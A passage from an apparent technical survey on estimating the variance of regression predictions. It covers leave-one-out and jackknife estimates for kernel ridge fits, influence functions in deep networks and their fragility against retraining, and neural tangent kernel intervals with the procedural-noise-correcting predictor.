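If K is invertible, every residual shrinks in proportion to λ as λ tends to zero, and the variance estimate shrinks in proportion to λ². In the leave-one-out residual the factor nλ cancels:

eᵢ = [(K + nλI)⁻¹y]ᵢ / [(K + nλI)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

This has a finite limit, which is generally not zero. (Leaving out a point here means keeping nλ the same.)

An example with two training points shows the effect. The kernel is exp(−|x − x′|), the training inputs are 0 and ln 2, their responses are 1 and 2, and the test input is halfway between them, at (ln 2)/2. The kernel value is 1/2 between the training inputs and 1/√2 between the test input and each training input. By symmetry, both responses get the same weight, w = (1/√2)/(1.5 + nλ). If the noise has variance σ² and the inputs are fixed, the true variance of the prediction is 2w²σ².

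| | nλ = 0.5 | nλ = 0.05 | nλ → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1.061 | 1.369 | 1.414 |
| Residuals | 0.125, 0.625 | 0.003, 0.094 | 0, 0 |
| Leave-one-out residuals | 0.333, 1.667 | 0.048, 1.524 | 0, 1.5 |
| Infinitesimal jackknife variance | 0.0156 | 0.00086 | 0 |
| Sum of squared leave-one-out changes | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| True variance due to noise | 0.25σ² | 0.42σ² | 0.44σ² |

Cutting nλ from 0.5 to 0.05 makes the prediction more sensitive to noise and raises its variance by two thirds, but the infinitesimal jackknife estimate falls to about an eighteenth of its previous value. The leave-one-out sum at least increases, as the variance does.

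Its limit is easy to check by refitting. Without the second point, the interpolating function is exp(−|x|), which predicts 0.707 at the test input instead of 1.414, a squared change of 0.5. Without the first point, the prediction stays at 1.414, so that point contributes nothing. The sum is a very rough estimate with only two points, but it does not become zero just because the model fits its training data.

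### Whether leave-one-out residuals restore coverage

Efron and Stein's inequality still holds, so the sum of squared leave-one-out changes is, on average, at least the true variance. The remaining questions are how much the sum overestimates the variance and whether the interval has the right centre.

Both have exact large-sample answers for the minimum-norm fit, the interpolating fit with the smallest squared coefficients, which ridge regression approaches as its penalty tends to zero. Suppose that the inputs are independent standard normal variables, that f is linear with standard deviation 1 across inputs, and that the noise also has standard deviation 1. Let a = n/p, which is now below 1. The n training inputs span a random n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional space, and the fit recovers only the part of the coefficient vector that lies in this subspace. Averaged over samples,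 the prediction is therefore a·f(x0), with a bias of −(1 − a)f(x0). For a typical fixed test input, in the limit of large n and p,

true variance = a(1 − a) + a/(1 − a),

sum of squared leave-one-out changes = a + a/(1 − a)².

In the true variance, the first term arises because different samples span different directions, and the second comes from the noise. The leave-one-out sum is exactly 1/(1 − a) times the true variance. The jackknife therefore overestimates the variance by a factor of 1/(1 − p/n) when p is below n and 1/(1 − n/p) when p is above n. The overestimate is largest near p = n and almost disappears when parameters greatly outnumber the data. At p = 10n, the jackknife variance is 11% too large.

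*Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression* (Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues, 2024) derived exact limits for ridge regression with any penalty, using the same kind of inputs and equal signal and noise variances. The limits agreed very closely with simulations. With a penalty close to zero and p above n, both the ordinary bootstrap and the residual bootstrap underestimated the variance. Like the infinitesimal jackknife, the residual bootstrap failed because it estimates the noise from residuals that are nearly zero. The ordinary jackknife overestimated the variance, but was closer to the true value than the ordinary bootstrap.

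Choosing the penalty that predicts best made the bootstrap variances considerably more accurate, although no method was consistent when p exceeded n. But this penalty also increases the bias relative to the standard error. Their equations simplify in this case. The bias is −v·f(x0) and the variance is v(1 − v), where

v = (√(a² + 4) − a)/2.

The table shows the consequences for nominal 95% intervals at a test input where f(x0) = 1, which is one standard deviation from its mean. The intervals for the minimum-norm fit use the jackknife variance, and those for the fit with the best penalty use the true variance.

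| p/n | Minimum norm: bias ÷ standard error | Coverage | Best penalty: bias ÷ standard error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 98.9% | 1.89 | 52.9% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 82.7% | 3.09 | 13.0% |
| 10 | 2.01 | 52.4% | 4.42 | 0.7% |

Leave-one-out residuals therefore correct most of the error in the variance estimate without making the intervals reliable. Coverage is high at p = 2n, but the intervals there extend 3.1 either side of the prediction, three times the standard deviation of f, and the fit has a larger mean squared error than predicting zero everywhere.

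Quenouille's correction does not remove this bias either. It is designed for a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but here the average prediction grows in proportion to n. The correction roughly doubles the average prediction, so at p = 10n it is 20% of f(x0) instead of 10%.

Intervals cover the regularised target more often than they cover f, but f is the function of interest and the target can be much smaller. With the best penalty at p = 10n, the target is n/(n + p), or 9%, of f. This is what the fit would approach if the amount of data grew without limit and the penalty per point stayed the same. The average prediction is 5% of f, about a fifth of a standard error from the target, so a 95% interval with the true variance would cover the target 94.6% of the time.

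No other use of the same data can remove the difficulty. Lei and colleagues note that when p exceeds n, inference about the coefficients is impossible without further assumptions. In a Bayesian analysis, the prior distribution on the coefficients is such an assumption. Clarté and colleagues compared the resampling variances with the posterior variance from the correct prior, and found that the resampling variances were too small when n/p was low, even with the best penalty. At that penalty the ridge estimate is the posterior mean, so the posterior variance equals the mean squared error and includes the squared bias. At p = 10n the posterior variance is 0.951, of which sampling variance makes up 0.046.

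Independent inputs of equal variance are an unfavourable case because f is then as likely to depend on directions the sample misses as on those it covers. If the inputs vary mostly along a few directions, and f depends mainly on those, a small sample can determine most of f even when p is much larger than n. Clarté and colleagues leave open whether such structure would help or hinder resampling methods.

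## Influence functions in deep networks from 2017, and why they can misjudge retraining

In least squares and ridge regression, exact formulas give the difference between the derivative's approximation and an actual refit. Neural networks have no such formulas, so the only check is to remove a training point, retrain and compare. Researchers began to do this with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which aimed to trace a network's prediction back to the training examples responsible for it rather than to build confidence intervals.

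Koh and Liang used the classical influence of training point i, −g₀ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, with g₀ as the gradient of the loss at a test point instead of the gradient of the prediction. Forming and inverting the Hessian H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, which is too many for a network with millions of parameters. They avoided forming H by solving for H⁻¹g₀ iteratively, using only products of H with other vectors, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient.

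For logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the predicted changes in test loss closely matched the changes after retraining. In a harder test, on a convolutional network trained on a tenth of the images, predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential training points. But this network had fewer parameters (2,616) than training images, and after removing each point, Koh and Liang continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps rather than retraining from scratch.

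### Which classical conditions fail

The classical theory needs a unique minimum, an invertible Hessian at that minimum, and training that reaches it. For the loss ½(y − f_θ(x))², the Hessian is

H = G − (1/n) Σ rᵢ∇²f_θ(xᵢ), with G = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ,

where rᵢ is the residual and gᵢ is the gradient of the prediction at xᵢ with respect to the parameters. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix. It combines only n vectors, so it has at least p − n zero eigenvalues when p exceeds n. The other term comes from the network's own curvature and can make eigenvalues negative. If the network interpolates, the residuals are zero and H equals G, which is singular whenever p exceeds n.

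Training also tends to stop before the loss reaches a minimum. Koh and Liang's convolutional network had not converged after 500,000 steps, and another 500,000 lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. If someone removes a point from the training data of such a network and resumes training, part of the change in its predictions comes from the extra training. Finally, retraining from a new random start can lead to different, equally good parameters, and a derivative at the current parameters cannot predict that change.

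### What damping repairs, and how it scales the variance

Replacing H with G removes the negative eigenvalues for any loss that is convex in the network's output, but it leaves the zero eigenvalues. Damping makes those positive by adding a constant λ to every diagonal entry, which raises every eigenvalue by λ. Koh and Liang applied damping to H, with λ = 0.01. In that case λ must exceed the size of the most negative eigenvalue, preferably by a wide margin. An eigenvalue of −0.009 would become 0.001, and the inverse matrix would multiply any gradient along that eigenvector by 1,000.

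Damping has the same effect as adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² to the loss, where θ̂ is the trained parameter vector. A damped influence therefore measures how the parameters would respond if this penalty held them close to θ̂. Unlike a ridge penalty, which is part of training, the damping penalty would not apply if the model were retrained on a new sample.

The choice of λ can dominate the variance estimate. Suppose the squared residuals are all about r², and let c_j be the component of the prediction's gradient along the eigenvector of G with eigenvalue μ_j. With the damped Gauss–Newton matrix, the infinitesimal jackknife variance is then

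V_IJ ≈ (r²/n) Σ c_j² μ_j/(μ_j + λ)².

Damping barely affects directions with μ_j much larger than λ. In directions with μ_j much smaller than λ, the contribution to the variance is proportional to 1/λ², so a tenfold increase in λ cuts it a hundredfold. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01, while later studies used λ = 0.001. In a direction with μ_j = 0.001, 0.8% of the undamped variance remains at λ = 0.01 and 25% at λ = 0.001, so the standard errors differ by a factor of 5.5.

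Correlations with retraining cannot show which value of λ is right. If λ is much larger than every eigenvalue, changing it multiplies all the influences by roughly the same number, which leaves the correlations almost unchanged.

Directions with μ_j = 0 contribute nothing to V_IJ for any positive λ, although a new sample could move the parameters along them. Damping also does not prevent the estimate from falling to zero when the model interpolates the training data.

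### The first large tests against retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, first tested a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, trained on the Iris dataset of flower measurements. With weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the parameters), the rank correlation between estimated and actual influence was 0.97. Without weight decay the Hessian was singular, and even with damping of 0.001 the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Approximate solutions for H⁻¹g₀ were only slightly worse than exact ones, so the approximation was not the main cause of the low correlations.

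They then tested standard image classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For each test image, they took the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence, removed each in turn, and continued training from the trained parameters for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives the Pearson correlations for the test image with the highest loss and for one with median loss.

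| Network | MNIST: highest loss | MNIST: median loss | MNIST: highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10: highest loss | CIFAR-10: median loss | CIFAR-10: highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.41 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
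| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The small CNN has Koh and Liang's architecture, and its high correlations do not carry over to larger networks. Weight decay greatly raised LeNet's correlations on both datasets, but VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet18 had higher correlations without it on CIFAR-10.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations for a ResNet-50 were below 0.15. The retraining results were also unreliable. Training for two more epochs (passes through the data) with no image removed changed the loss on one test image by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single image. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the metrics and procedures behind such tests and considered the cause of the fragility still unclear.

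### Where the discrepancy comes from

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between an influence estimate and retraining from scratch into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original starting values and retraining from the trained parameters.
- The proximity gap comes from the damping penalty, which keeps the parameters near their trained values.
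- The non-convergence gap arises because an unfinished network would change with more training even if no point were missing.
- The linearisation error comes from replacing the remaining response with its first-order approximation.
- The solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian product only approximately.

They measured each part as a distance between network outputs, for networks ranging from small regression models to a two-layer language model. The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the discrepancy on every task. For most networks, the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. The linearisation error was smaller in wider networks and with more damping, but more damping also increased the proximity gap.

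Influence functions therefore approximate something other than retraining. Bae and colleagues named it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For squared error, it gives the parameters that minimise

(1/2n) Σ (f_θ(xⱼ) − f_θ̂(xⱼ))² − (1/n)ℓᵢ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖².

The first term replaces the training responses with the network's own predictions, so the network's current parameters already minimise it. The second term removes point i, and the third is the damping penalty. The table shows the Pearson correlation of influence estimates with three measures of the change in test loss on MNIST.

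| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen training images for each network. With only 20 images, the measured correlation falls outside ±0.44 about one time in twenty even when the true correlation is zero, so most of the retraining correlations are indistinguishable from zero. Random images also have smaller effects than the highly influential ones that Basu and colleagues chose, so noise in retraining matters more.

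Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a quantity other than the effect of retraining, and so are not inherently fragile. This defence is reasonable when the aim is to find mislabelled examples, but it does not help with a confidence interval, because the variance of f̂(x0) depends on what training from scratch on another sample would produce. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues more generally that attribution research should separate the target quantity from its approximation.

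### Influence when training is random

Retraining from scratch usually also changes the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines influence as a change in the distribution of outputs over training runs. Removing a point may change the average output, the spread of outputs, or both. In one example, it barely moved the average but sharply increased the spread. The paper describes leave-one-out retraining as noisy rather than broken, because removing one point from a large dataset changes the distribution only slightly. *f-INE* (2025) addresses the same problem with hypothesis testing.

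The noise severely inflates a jackknife variance estimate. Let τ² be the procedural variance, and suppose every network is trained with a fresh seed. Each leave-one-out change then includes the difference between two independent seed effects, which has variance 2τ². The jackknife sums the squared changes over n points, so the noise adds 2nτ² to the estimate on average.

For example, if n = 1,000 and the procedural variance is one tenth of the data variance, the excess is 200 times the data variance, and a confidence interval for the average prediction over seeds would be about 14 times too wide. Averaging several networks for each dataset reduces the excess, but getting it down to 10% of the data variance would require 2,000 networks for each of 1,001 datasets, about two million in all.

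Tukey's version of the formula halves the excess to nτ². Subtracting an estimate of nτ² would correct the average, but if the seed effects are roughly normal, a random error with standard deviation τ²√(2n) would remain. In the example, this standard deviation is 4.5 times the data variance.

Influence functions avoid this noise because all n derivatives come from one trained network, but their values still depend on the seed. Averaging each influence over several networks before squaring brings the estimate closer to the variance of the networks' average prediction.

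Mlodozeniec and colleagues also justify influence functions without requiring a unique minimum. They study unrolled differentiation, which applies the chain rule through every training step. If the step sizes decrease suitably and training approaches a local minimum, the resulting derivative converges to the usual formula with a pseudoinverse in place of H⁻¹, plus a component along the flat directions. The pseudoinverse inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zero ones at zero. The theorem assumes that the removed point's gradient has no component along the flat directions and that the nonzero eigenvalues stay away from zero.

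In a regression test on concrete strength, estimates from influence functions and unrolled differentiation had a correlation of about 0.9 with each other late in training. Both methods compute derivatives, so their agreement does not show how well either predicts the effect of retraining.

### Bayesian influence without an inverse Hessian

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the trained network with a probability distribution over parameters near it. Giving point i more weight changes the average of f_θ(x0) over this distribution at the rate

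−Cov(ℓᵢ(θ), f_θ(x0)).

Random sampling of parameters can estimate this covariance without inverting a Hessian. The rate is for weights that start at 1 instead of 1/n, so it corresponds to IFᵢ/n. The infinitesimal jackknife variance is therefore the sum of the squared covariances. The variance estimate for bagged ensembles has the same form, but uses resampled data instead of sampled parameters.

The sampling distribution includes a term (γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² that keeps θ near the trained parameters. To first order, the result equals a damped influence function, so γ affects the variance much as damping does. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to choose γ. Sampling error in each covariance also adds to the sum of squares, as it does in an ensemble with too few members.

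Their main test retrained a network on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and correlated the predicted losses with the actual ones. The Bayesian method matched the correlation of the best classical approximation but took about five times as long on this network of roughly two million parameters. On the largest language models they timed, it was about 100 times faster than the classical method. It was worse than the classical method at predicting the results of fine-tuning a small language model, and they attribute this to the difficulty of sampling.

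Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained language models with and without sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, and checked whether three influence methods could identify those sentences. On average the highest-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact. The scores used gradients rescaled to unit length so that a few large gradients would not dominate. Rescaling suits a ranking but discards the magnitudes that a variance estimate needs.

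### Why a good correlation does not ensure a good variance

When someone adds up influences to predict the effect of removing a group of points, independent errors partly cancel. In a variance estimate they cannot, because every squared error is positive. If each estimated effect is the true effect plus an independent error with mean zero, the expected sum of squares is

Σ (true effect)² + Σ (error variance).

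If the effects also average zero and have correlation ρ with the estimates, the variance estimate is 1/ρ² times what it should be. This factor is 1.35 for the correlation of 0.86 that Koh and Liang found, and 4 for a correlation of 0.5.

The variance estimate can also be too small. If the estimated effects are smoothed versions of the true ones, so that each true effect equals its estimate plus independent variation, the variance estimate is ρ² times what it should be. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore compatible with a variance estimate four times too large or four times too small, even with no overall error of scale. If every estimated influence is exactly ten times its true value, the correlation is still 1 but the variance estimate is 100 times too large. Tests of influence functions mostly report correlations, so they give little evidence about whether an interval has the right width.

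### Early influence-based intervals

The first uses of these derivatives to quantify a network's uncertainty mostly concerned new responses or class probabilities, not the regression function f(x0).

Alaa and van der Schaar (2020), in *Discriminative Jackknife*, built prediction intervals from leave-one-out predictions and errors. Let f̂₍ᵢ₎ be the network trained without point i, and eᵢ its error at that point. For a nominal level of 1 − α, the interval runs roughly from the α quantile of f̂₍ᵢ₎(x0) − |eᵢ| to the 1 − α quantile of f̂₍ᵢ₎(x0) + |eᵢ|. To avoid training n networks, they approximate each f̂₍ᵢ₎ with a Taylor series in the weight of point i:

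θ̂₍ᵢ₎ = θ̂ − (1/n)I⁽¹⁾ + (1/2n²)I⁽²⁾ − …

Here I⁽¹⁾ is the ordinary influence of point i on the parameters, and I⁽²⁾ is the second derivative, or second-order influence. In practice they stop at second order. (Their published algorithm subtracts every term, which gives the second-order term the wrong sign. In linear regression, this would multiply the first-order change by 1 − hᵢ instead of 1 + hᵢ, where hᵢ is the leverage, and so move it away from the refit.)

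Their theorem guarantees that the interval covers a new response with probability at least 1 − 2α, on average over training samples and test points, as the number of terms in the series tends to infinity. A nominal 90% interval is therefore guaranteed only 80% coverage, and the guarantee doesn't apply to the two-term version. The series must also reproduce the result of retraining without point i, which is doubtful for a network with many minima because the series starts from a solution trained with point i included.

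In tests on four small regression datasets, nominal 90% intervals contained between 93.8% and 99.8% of new responses. Deep ensembles, whose spread leaves out the noise, covered at most 24%. On simulated data, first-order influence gave intervals of constant width, while adding the second-order term widened them where training points were scarce. The computation grows in proportion to both n and p, which Alaa and van der Schaar regard as the method's main limitation.

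*Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation* (Lu, Ie and Sha, 2020) applies the infinitesimal jackknife to classification. It treats the parameters as normally distributed around the trained values, with the covariance given by the sandwich variance or a simpler matrix such as the inverse Hessian. A linear approximation then gives a variance s² for each of the network's raw scores. With two classes, the method divides the score by approximately √(1 + πs²/8) before converting it to a probability. A score of 2 normally gives a probability of 88%, but with s² = 4 it gives 78%.

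The inverse Hessian worked better than the sandwich variance in their tests. They also rescale the covariance by a factor tuned on held-out data, so s² no longer estimates the variance over new training samples. They note that the classical theory does not fully apply to networks, because the data do not uniquely determine a network's parameters. The output is an adjusted class probability with no coverage guarantee.

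*Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) returns to prediction intervals. Full conformal prediction adds the test input to the training data with a trial response, retrains the model, and keeps the trial response unless its residual is unusually large compared with the others. Repeated for every possible response, this gives a set of kept responses with at least the nominal average coverage at any sample size, if the data are independent draws from one distribution and training treats all points alike.

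The 2025 method trains the network only once. It uses the Gauss–Newton matrix to approximate the effect of adding the test point, and it linearises the network so that every residual is a linear function of the trial response. The interval can then be calculated as in ridge regression. The exact guarantee requires treating the test point and the training points alike, but this approximation starts from a network trained without the test point. The guarantee therefore holds only to the extent that the approximation matches actual retraining. Even then, it concerns average coverage of new responses, not coverage of f(x0) at a chosen input.

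## Exact coverage for very wide networks, proved in 2023

Kernel ridge regression can have infinitely many parameters and still give intervals with asymptotically exact coverage, but influence functions in ordinary networks have no such guarantee. Huang and colleagues extended the kernel result to neural networks so wide that training them is equivalent to kernel ridge regression. They first removed the randomness caused by the starting weights, then applied the kernel theorem to what remained.

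### Why a very wide network is nearly linear

Let θ_b be the random starting values of a network's parameters, u(x) the network's output before training, and g(x) the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters. The linearised network is the first-order expansion

f_lin(x) = u(x) + g(x)ᵀ(θ − θ_b).

This can be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in θ. It is therefore a linear model whose features are the p entries of g(x), and its kernel is

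k(x, x′) = g(x)ᵀg(x′).

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced this kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). In a finite network, the kernel is random at the start and changes during training. They proved that the initial kernel approaches a fixed function as the width grows, and that in the infinite-width limit it stays constant throughout training.

A network with one layer of q hidden units shows why. Write its output as

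f(x) = (1/√q) Σ a_j φ(v_jᵀx),

where the a_j and v_j are weights and φ is the activation function, such as tanh or ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero). Its kernel is

k(x, x′) = (1/q) Σ [φ(v_jᵀx)φ(v_jᵀx′) + a_j² φ′(v_jᵀx)φ′(v_jᵀx′) xᵀx′].

The starting weights of different units are independent, so this is an average of q independent terms and approaches its expected value as q grows. Training spreads the change in output across all q units, so a change of about 1/√q in each weight is enough to change the output by a fixed amount. Changes that small leave the gradients almost unchanged.

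Experiments show both effects. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025) finds that, for networks fitted to particle-physics data, the starting kernel varies less between random starts when the networks are wider. In *Globally Convergent Variational Inference* (2025), a network with 1,024 hidden units trained on a toy problem was nearly identical to its linearised version.

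### Training as a kernel ridge fit

Huang and colleagues train the network to minimise

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f_θ(xᵢ))² + λ‖θ − θ_b‖².

The penalty pulls the parameters towards their starting values instead of towards zero. For the linearised network, with δ = θ − θ_b, the loss becomes

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − u(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)ᵀδ)² + λ‖δ‖².

This is ridge regression with features g(xᵢ) and responses yᵢ − u(xᵢ), so it has a single minimum. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, approaches that minimum as training continues. The result is their Proposition 3.1:

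f̂(x0) = u(x0) + k(x0)ᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹(y − u).

Here u without an argument is the vector of the untrained network's outputs at the training inputs, and K and k(x0) contain NTK values. The trained network's output equals its initial output plus a kernel ridge fit to the residuals, which are the training responses minus u.

With the weights w = (K + nλI)⁻¹k(x0), as in kernel ridge regression, the prediction separates into two parts:

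f̂(x0) = wᵀy + [u(x0) − wᵀu].

The first part is the ordinary kernel ridge prediction, which is the same for every random start. The bracketed term is the error that the kernel fit would make at x0 if it were fitted to the untrained function's values at the training inputs. This term doesn't depend on the responses. It accounts for all the procedural variability because gradient flow uses the whole dataset at every moment, so there is no random data order.

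The earlier example with two training points illustrates this. It uses the Laplace kernel, exp(−|x − x′|), which is a reasonable substitute for the NTK of a ReLU network. *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (2020) proves that the two kernels define the same space of functions, and *An Empirical Analysis of the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) describes this as a result for inputs on a sphere. With responses 1 and 2 and nλ = 0.5, both weights are 0.354 and the kernel ridge prediction is 1.061.

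Suppose an untrained network outputs 0.6 and −0.2 at the training inputs and 0.5 at the test input. The bracket is then 0.5 − 0.354 × 0.4 = 0.359, and the trained network predicts 1.419. Another random start would give a different prediction from the same data. Removing the penalty hardly reduces this dependence on the starting values. As nλ tends to zero, the network interpolates the data, but the bracket is still 0.311.

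### What averaging networks removes

For a given dataset, the predictions of the m networks in a deep ensemble are independent and have the same mean, f̄(x0), so averaging them divides their variance by m. Adding the variation between datasets gives Huang and colleagues' Proposition 3.2:

Var(ensemble) = Var(f̄(x0)) + (1/m) E[Var(f̂(x0) | data)].

The first term is the data variance, which averaging networks does not reduce. If the data variance is 1 and the procedural variance is 4, a single network has variance 5, an ensemble of five has 1.8, and an infinite ensemble has 1.

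The ensemble may also have to grow with the dataset. At a fixed penalty, the data variance falls in proportion to 1/n, but the procedural variance does not fall to zero because the penalty always leaves part of the untrained function unfitted. The number of networks, m, must grow faster than n for the procedural variance to become negligible by comparison. Bootstrapping such an ensemble R times to estimate the data variance would require training Rm networks.

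### Subtracting the procedural noise

The procedural-noise-correcting (PNC) predictor removes the procedural variance with only two trained networks:

1. Draw random starting weights and train a network on the data.
2. Find ū(xᵢ), the average output of untrained networks at each training input.
3. Train a second network from the same starting weights, with the responses yᵢ replaced by ū(xᵢ).
4. Subtract the second network's prediction at x0 from the first network's, and add ū(x0).

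By Proposition 3.1, the second network predicts u(x0) + wᵀ(ū − u). Subtracting this cancels every term that contains u and leaves

ū(x0) + wᵀ(y − ū),

which is exactly f̄(x0), the prediction of an infinite ensemble.

With the usual starting distribution, the weights in the last layer are as likely to be positive as negative, so ū is zero and the second network trains on responses that are all zero. Training moves its parameters only as far as needed to fit these zeros, so the network keeps part of its initial output away from the training inputs. In the two-point example it would predict 0.359 at x0, and subtracting this from 1.419 gives the kernel ridge prediction of 1.061.

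Huang and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with d inputs, each uniform between 0 and 0.2. The regression function was the sum of the sines of the inputs, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001. They used ReLU networks with 32 hidden units per training point. The table gives mean squared errors for n = 1,024, in units of 10⁻⁵. The figures in brackets are predictions from Proposition 3.2, assuming that the gap between one network and the PNC predictor is entirely procedural variance.

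| Inputs d | One network | Two averaged | Five averaged | PNC predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.98 | 5.75 (3.94) | 1.72 (2.11) | 0.892 |
| 4 | 22.3 | 16.5 (13.3) | 8.50 (7.84) | 4.22 |
| 8 | 85.4 | 59.1 (52.8) | 37.9 (33.2) | 20.2 |
| 16 | 316 | 191 (195) | 120 (123) | 74.4 |

For 16 inputs, the predictions are within 3% of the measured errors. They are least accurate for two inputs, where the results varied most over the ten repetitions. By this calculation, procedural variance made up 76% to 87% of a single network's error. The PNC predictor also had a lower average error than five averaged networks in all 47 of the paper's comparisons, even though five networks take 2.5 times as much training. Fifteen of those comparisons used real datasets with added noise.

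These gains are partly due to the very small noise in the simulations. With noisier responses, data variance would be a larger share of the error, so the same subtraction would reduce the total by a smaller proportion.

One network is enough if its initial output is zero. Huang and colleagues point out that its weights cannot all start at zero, because the theory needs them to be random. To get zero output from random weights, Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, duplicates each random hidden unit and gives the two copies output weights of +1 and −1, so that they cancel until training begins.

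Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, instead subtract the untrained network's output from the current output throughout training. This requires storing the starting weights but training only once. In the infinite-width limit, this method gives the same prediction as the PNC predictor.

### The interval and what it assumes

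The PNC prediction is a kernel ridge fit to y − ū, so the kernel theorem applies to it. Theorem 3.5 of Huang and colleagues states that it is asymptotically normal around the regularised target, with the NTK as the kernel. Theorem B.8 gives the infinitesimal jackknife variance V_IJ, which simplifies to the same centred sum as for any kernel ridge fit, Σ (w_j r_j − c)², where r_j is now the residual of the PNC predictor at training point j and c is the average of the products w_j r_j. Theorem B.9 then states that the PNC prediction ± 1.96√V_IJ has asymptotically exact coverage of the regularised target. The theorems keep the conditions of the kernel theorem: independent draws from one population, inputs in a closed and bounded set, a kernel with more than d/2 continuous derivatives, a penalty λ that approaches a positive limit faster than 1/√n, and bounded responses. They also assume that:

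- the network is infinitely wide, so its gradients stay constant during training;
- the network uses the scaling that gives the NTK a finite limit, and its starting weights are independent standard normal variables;
- training follows gradient flow on the whole dataset for an unlimited time, with squared loss and a penalty towards the starting weights.

### Kernel smoothness and bounded responses

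The smoothness condition fails for ReLU networks, including the ones in the paper's own experiments. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, the NTK of two inputs of length 1 at an angle t to each other is

k = (1/π)[2(π − t) cos t + sin t] = 2 − t/π + terms of order t².

The angle t cannot be negative, so the kernel has a sharp peak and no derivative where the two inputs coincide. Bietti and Mairal had already found a related problem in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019): the distance between the features of two nearby inputs shrinks only as the square root of the distance between the inputs.

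*A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (2021) shows that the kernel itself, as a function of one input, has a bounded slope near the peak, which is consistent with the expansion above. The paper also describes the kernel as differentiable at the peak, but the term −t/π rules this out. For deeper networks, *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates* (2023) gives a weaker guarantee of smoothness, bounding changes in the kernel by a multiple of the distance to the power 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the depth. Networks with tanh units do not have this problem, because tanh is smooth.

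For squared loss, however, neither the smoothness condition nor the bound on the responses is necessary. Let f_λ be the regularised target, k_x the function k(·, x), and T_n the operator that turns a function h into (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ)k_xᵢ. Comparing the equations that define the fit and the target gives

(T_n + λ)(f̂ − f_λ) = (1/n) Σ [(yᵢ − f_λ(xᵢ))k_xᵢ − λf_λ].

The right side is an average of n independent random functions with mean zero. If the kernel is continuous and bounded and the responses have finite variance, √n times that average is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem for function spaces of this kind. T_n approaches a fixed operator, and the inverse of T_n + λ has norm at most 1/λ. The prediction at x0 is therefore asymptotically normal even if the kernel is not differentiable.

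The variance estimate is consistent under the same conditions, because the fitted function and the weights (multiplied by n) both converge uniformly to their limits. The corner in the ReLU kernel therefore does not invalidate the interval. However, the argument requires λ to have a positive limit.

### The penalty and the length of training

Huang and colleagues set λ to 10⁻¹⁰ in their experiments to bring the regularised target close to f. With 1,024 points, nλ is then about 10⁻⁷, and a network trained to convergence would nearly interpolate the data, leaving V_IJ close to zero. An accurate V_IJ requires a much larger penalty, which would move the target further from f.

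They also treat approximation error as negligible, because wide networks can approximate any continuous function. But the network they define has no biases. If its units are ReLUs, doubling the input always doubles the output, so the network cannot approximate even a nonzero constant, however wide it is. Adding a constant input solves the problem.
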